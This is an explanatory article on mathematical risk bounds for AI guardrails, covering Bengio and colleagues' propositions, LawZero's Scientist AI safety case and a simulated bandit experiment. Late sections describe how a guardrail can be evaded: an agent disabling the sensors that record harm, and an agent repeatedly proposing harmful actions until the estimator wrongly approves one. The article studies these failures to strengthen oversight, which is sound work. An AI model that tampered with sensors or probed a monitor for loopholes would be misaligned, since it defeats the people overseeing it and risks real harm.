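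The proposition doesn't give a value for N, so it provides no way to check whether a guardrail has enough data. With each observation, the log ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's grows on average by the KL divergence between their predictions, which can be very small. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000 and the rate under a rival theory is two in 1,000, each patient adds about 0.0003 nats on average. Shifting the odds by a factor of 100 then typically takes about 15,000 patients.

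### A bound that holds at all times

An agent's observations are not independent, because earlier results influence what it does next. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove further results that assume neither independence nor distinct theories, though the true theory must still have a positive prior probability.

By Proposition 4.2, for any δ between 0 and 1, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the posterior of the true theory never drops below δ · P(i*).

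To prove it, let W = 1/P(i* | D). When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z)/p*(z), where p*(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z and m(z) is the predictive probability of z. Since z comes from the true theory, the expected new value of W is

Σ p*(z) · W · m(z)/p*(z) = W · Σ m(z) ≤ W

where the sums run over the observations that are possible under the true theory. A quantity like W, which never rises in expectation, is called a *supermartingale*. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale starting at W₀ has a probability of at most W₀/λ of ever reaching λ. Here W₀ is 1/P(i*), and setting λ = 1/(δP(i*)) makes that probability δ.

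Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that earns no profit on average. If the price had more than a δ probability of growing by a factor of 1/δ, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling when it reached that level.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, the only rival theory is that it has two heads, and each theory has a prior of 1/2. W starts at 2. After one toss, it is 3 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, so its average is still 2. With δ = 0.1, the proposition limits the chance that the fair theory's posterior ever falls below 0.05 to 10 percent. The actual chance is about 3 percent, because this happens only if the first five tosses are all heads.

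In other cases the limit is almost exact. Suppose the true theory has a small prior and gives the first observation probability δ, a rival theory gives it probability 1, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to about δ times its prior and stays there.

Two bounds on harm follow. Proposition 4.3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

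h(i*) ≤ max P(i | D) · h(i) / (δP(i*))

where the maximum is over all theories. It holds because the true theory is one of them, and Proposition 4.2 makes its own term at least h(i*).

Proposition 4.5 uses a shortlist instead of dividing by a small number. Theories are ranked by posterior, and a theory is on the shortlist if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it, where α is a chosen number between 0 and 1. If i* is the true theory and α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, h(i*) is at most the highest h(i) on the shortlist, at all times and for every action. This bound holds because the true theory is itself on the shortlist. By Proposition 4.2, its posterior stays above α with probability at least 1 − δ, and every theory with a posterior of at least α makes the shortlist because the combined posterior is never more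 than 1.

### Three theories about one action

The table shows three theories about a proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.024 |

The predictive probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.0256. Theory C contributes 94 percent of it.

With α = 0.02, C is on the shortlist because 0.03 is more than 0.02 × 1, so the cautious bound is 0.8. With α = 0.05, C is off the shortlist. B stays on because 0.07 is more than 0.05 × 0.97, and the bound falls to 0.01, which is lower than the predictive probability. Using that bound, a guardrail with a 2 percent threshold would approve the action, although it would reject the same action if it used the predictive probability.

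The guarantee for each α depends on the priors. If each theory had a prior of 1/3, the chance that the guarantee fails would be just over 6 percent for α = 0.02 and just over 15 percent for α = 0.05.

With the same priors, Proposition 4.5 can give a much tighter bound than Proposition 4.3. If the designer accepts a 10 percent chance of failure, α can be 0.033, which excludes C from the shortlist. Proposition 4.5 then gives a bound of 0.01, while Proposition 4.3 gives 0.024/0.033, or about 0.72. If the designer accepts only a 5 percent chance, the shortlist includes C and Proposition 4.5 gives a bound of 0.8. Proposition 4.3 gives 1.44, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1.

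### What the predictive probability guarantees

Suppose a network reports only the predictive probability R, without the theories behind it. Since R is a sum of non-negative terms, it is at least as large as the true theory's term, P(i* | D) · h(i*). Proposition 4.2 then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

h(i*) ≤ R / (δP(i*))

This bound follows directly from Bengio and colleagues' result, though they don't state it. It is never tighter than the bound in Proposition 4.3, which divides only the largest term by the same number.

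If the true theory has a prior of 10⁻⁶ and the designer accepts a failure chance of 0.01, R is divided by their product, 10⁻⁸. For R = 0.0256, the bound is 2.56 million, which is valid but uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee a true risk of at most 1 percent, R would have to be at most 10⁻¹⁰. Even a prior of 10⁻⁶ is generous, because if the prior halves with every bit needed to write a theory down, a theory of just 20 bits gets about 10⁻⁶.

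Suppose a designer knows only the predictive probability of harm, R, and that the true theory's posterior is at least w. No formula can then guarantee that the true risk is below R/w, or below 1 if R/w is larger than that. The true theory could have a posterior of exactly w and a harm probability of R/w, while every other theory assigns the action zero probability of harm.

The shortlist also needs an α below 10⁻⁸ in this example, but it can still give a useful bound. Suppose R is 0.0001. If every theory assigns the action a harm probability of 0.0001, the shortlist bound is 0.0001. If one theory with a posterior of 0.0001 assigns a harm probability of 1 and the rest assign 0, the bound is 1. The bound from R alone is 10,000 in both cases, because R is the same average over different theories, as with the fair coin and the trick coin.

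### The case for expected harm

A defender of the predictive probability can reply that a single decision doesn't require a bound on the true risk. If rejecting a safe action carries a loss of 1 and harm carries a loss of 100, approving the action minimizes expected loss when R is below about 1 percent. This calculation uses only R, which already includes the dangerous theory at its proper weight. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede the same point for an agent that must decide.

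Someone who trusts the prior can get a useful bound from R. By Markov's inequality, the posterior probability that the true risk is at least r is no more than R/r. If R is 0.0001, there is at most a 1 percent chance that the true risk is 1 percent or higher. The bounds of Bengio and colleagues are for someone who trusts the prior less, because they hold whichever theory is true, provided that theory's prior probability is not too small.

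The defence works for one decision, but guardrails make many. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with a 1 percent predictive probability of harm. If the risks are independent, the probability that at least one action causes harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If all the risks depend on one unknown, such as whether a part used in every action is faulty, that probability is only 1 percent, but if the part is faulty, all 100 actions cause harm.

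The expected number of harmful actions is 1 in both cases. If even one harmful action would do irreversible damage, the independent risks are far worse. If people could recover from one accident but not from a hundred at once, the shared risk may be worse. Trying one action first is a better precaution when the actions share the unknown, because a safe result then shows that the other 99 are safe, while with independent risks it gives no information about them.

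The defender can't tell which case applies from the 100 separate probabilities. If the predictor also gives a joint probability for the whole series, the defender can tell, and can keep judging by expected harm. Without one, the only safe procedure is to add the separate probabilities. Keeping the total below 1 percent then requires a limit of 0.01 percent per action, which would rule out many actions that are acceptable together.

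### The guardrail in LawZero's safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the Scientist AI's predictor. LawZero plans to use the Scientist AI to monitor advanced AI systems and block their harmful actions.

The guardrail in this argument uses the predictive probability rather than searching for the worst plausible theory. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, the system withholds it. For example, a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.0256 multiplies the odds by about 26.

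Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard by itself raises the estimated risk. This is true of theory C, which accounts for most of the predictive risk in the example above. But a theory with a posterior probability of 0.0001 adds at most 0.0001 to the estimate, even if harm is certain under that theory.

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, assuming that training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. A predictor is dangerous in this sense if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of harm too far. That risk is measured under the exact Bayesian posterior, which may differ from the truth. According to the paper, the theorems don't settle whether this posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

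The paper also uses the term *epistemic caution* in a narrow sense. A network is epistemically cautious if it rarely gives a near-certain answer where the exact Bayesian would not. This limits errors due to insufficient computation but does not address disagreement among theories. A network that reports 0.0256 for the action above is cautious in this sense, although one of the theories gives a risk of 0.8.

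Here too, many releases could each pass the guardrail and still add up to a serious risk. The safety argument therefore separately assumes that the total risk from the series stays within a limit when the guardrail uses the exact posterior. One suggestion is to divide a risk budget among the releases.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compared four guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. The reward for pulling an arm is the number of these features it has, plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all start with the same prior probability.

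The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but if a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the expected reward of the best arm, averaged over random machines, so the most attractive arms tend to be the most dangerous. This design is meant to imitate cases where something the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

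| Guardrail | Probability that it compares with the threshold |
|---|---|
| Cheating | Harm under the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know |
| Predictive | Harm averaged over the posterior |
| Proposition 3.3 | Harm under the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm |
| Proposition 4.5 | Highest probability of harm on the shortlist |

The experimenters measured average rewards and explosions over 10,000 episodes at several thresholds. The predictive guardrail allowed no explosions at low thresholds. At higher thresholds it allowed many, and the agent generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail. Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10 percent. This is another effect of repetition, because 25 pulls that each carry a 10 percent risk have a 93 percent chance overall of causing at least one explosion.

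With α close to 0, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, it performed much like the predictive guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and lower rewards and sometimes with fewer explosions and higher rewards. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as conservative as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low α, although the experiment violated Proposition 3.3's assumptions.

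The cautious bounds therefore had no clear advantage over the predictive probability. But the experiment was unusually favorable to the predictive guardrail. Its predictive probability was calibrated because the agent's prior was the same uniform distribution that the hidden list was drawn from, and the exact posterior was easy to compute with only 1,024 theories. We can't assume that a real guardrail will have a prior that matches so well.

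The intermediate values of α also gave no useful guarantee. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so limiting the chance of failure to 5 percent requires an α below about 0.00005. At the start of an episode, when all the theories are tied, the shortlist holds at most 1/α theories. With α = 0.1, the guardrail uses only ten theories, which it picks by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, and leaves out the other 1,014. This may be one reason it sometimes did worse than the predictive guardrail, which averages over all 1,024.

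Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also checked how often the highest harm probability on the shortlist was above the true one, this time with an agent that chose arms uniformly at random. For large α, it was above the true one much more often than the theorem guarantees. But this good overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low, so a bound can hold for most actions and still fail for those that are most important for a guardrail to stop.

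### Searching for the worst plausible theory

To compute a shortlist bound, a system needs a set of theories, the posterior of each, and the probability of harm that each assigns to any proposed action. An ensemble supplies one theory per network, but it usually has only a few networks. Even if its members were exact draws from the posterior, an ensemble of ten would have a 74 percent chance of missing theory C. A 95 percent chance of including C requires about 100 networks. For a theory with a posterior of 10⁻⁸, the same chance requires about 300 million.

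Hypermodels and epinets produce a sample theory for every value of the index z, so an algorithm can search over z for the highest risk instead of relying on random draws to find it. Suppose z is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian, and an epinet's log-odds of harm for some action are −5 + 2z. The risk is 0.7 percent at z = 0, 27 percent at z = 2 and 73 percent at z = 3, and it approaches 1 as z grows. The search therefore needs a limit on z, which serves the same purpose as α. Limiting z to between −2 and 2 covers 95 percent of draws and gives a bound of 27 percent.

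The propositions don't cover this procedure because they require a countable list of theories, whereas z is continuous and any single value of it has probability 0. The bound also depends on the epinet's assumptions. Halving the scale of the epinet's contribution would lower the bound from 27 to 5 percent.

A sequence model can supply theories through predictive resampling, which treats each long simulated continuation as one theory, but this takes far more computation per theory than an epinet does. Evidential networks and pair predictors give a spread for one input at a time. If the spread is accurate, it is enough to compute an upper limit for one action, but it doesn't show whether two actions would cause harm under the same theory. A predictor of excess loss gives the size of an error but no theories that could explain it, so it can't support a search over theories.

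A guardrail could also use the Scientist AI's predictor, which estimates the probability of one statement given another, to estimate how likely a hypothesis is and how risky the action would be if the hypothesis were true. For theory C, these estimates should be 3 percent and 80 percent. The design already includes a component called the Explainer, which proposes such hypotheses, but the system averages over them. Searching them for the worst case would fit a proposal by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues to base bounds on partial explanations, which they compare to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong.

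Such a search would have to exclude statements about the outcomes of chance events. Suppose an action causes harm only if a fair coin lands tails, so the true risk is 0.5. The statement "the coin will land tails" has a probability of 0.5 and, if true, makes harm certain. A search that treated it as a theory would give a risk of 1. The guardrail must therefore separate hypotheses about the true probabilities from guesses about the outcome, which is the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

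Even with the right kind of hypotheses, the search has to run for every proposed action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest training a network to sample the most cautious plausible theories directly. They also warn that approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior.

### Missing theories

If the true theory is not on the list, its prior is 0 and no positive α satisfies the condition α < δP(i*). If the designer of the guardrail above had never thought of theory C, A and B would share the posterior, and the highest risk on the shortlist would be at most 0.01, even if C were true and the actual risk were 0.8.

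More data may not reveal that the true theory is missing from the learner's list. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner with only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and one that it is equally biased towards tails. The learner's posterior swings back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each theory in turn. With independent data, the posterior usually concentrates on whichever theories on the list best predict the observations. But a theory can predict the observations well and still be wrong about an action that nobody has tried.

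A longer list of theories is less likely to omit the true one, but it gives each theory a smaller prior. LawZero's safety case assumes that someone could write down at least one correct causal model in words, mathematics or computer code of unlimited length, and it gives shorter models higher priors. If each additional bit halves the prior, a model of 1,000 bits gets about 10⁻³⁰¹. To include a correct model of that length, the shortlist would have to include other theories almost as improbable, and some of these may imply that nearly any action is harmful. Limiting this overcaution is another open problem. One idea is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour for the agent.

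If each weight setting of a neural network is treated as a theory, the prior probabilities are even smaller. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. Many of them make the same predictions, and pooling these would increase the prior of the true theory if any setting matched it, but nobody knows by how much.

Sometimes the correct theory is among those being considered, but no ordinary data can favour it. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs, and another describes when the system's sensors record harm. They make identical predictions as long as the sensors work, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If an agent then proposes to disable the sensors, this may be harmful under the theory about actual harm, while the theory about recorded harm predicts that no harm will be recorded.

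If the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the theory about records, the predictive probability of harm could be as low as 1 percent, however much data the system has collected. With a small enough α, the shortlist very probably contains both theories until the sensors first fail. A guardrail that uses the shortlist can therefore reject the first attempt to tamper with the sensors.

### Errors in the estimates

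All these results assume exact posteriors, which a neural network can only approximate. The shortlist is especially sensitive to errors because a theory is either on it or off it. Suppose α is 0.02 and the network gives theory C a posterior of 0.01 instead of 0.03, adding the difference to theory A. C drops off the shortlist and the bound falls from 0.8 to 0.01. The predictive probability falls too, but only from 0.0256 to 0.0096.

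A designer who knows that the estimated posteriors are never too low by more than a factor of k can restore the guarantee by dividing α by k, but this increases overcaution. If the designer knows only that the estimates are within some fixed distance of the true posteriors, and that distance is larger than α, no theory can safely be left out. Leaving out any theory at an α of 10⁻⁸ would therefore require estimates accurate to about eight decimal places.

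A predictive probability needs less precision than a cautious risk bound. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a safety margin based on the size of the network's error. For example, if the network is within 0.2 percentage points of the exact Bayesian probability, a guardrail with a limit of 1 percent should approve only actions with an estimated risk below 0.8 percent. The margin doesn't account for the difference between the exact Bayesian probability and the true probability.

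It also relies on an error limit that holds for most queries, but an agent's proposals may not be typical. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask how to make sure an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that keeps proposing different harmful actions has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one approved within 30,000 attempts.
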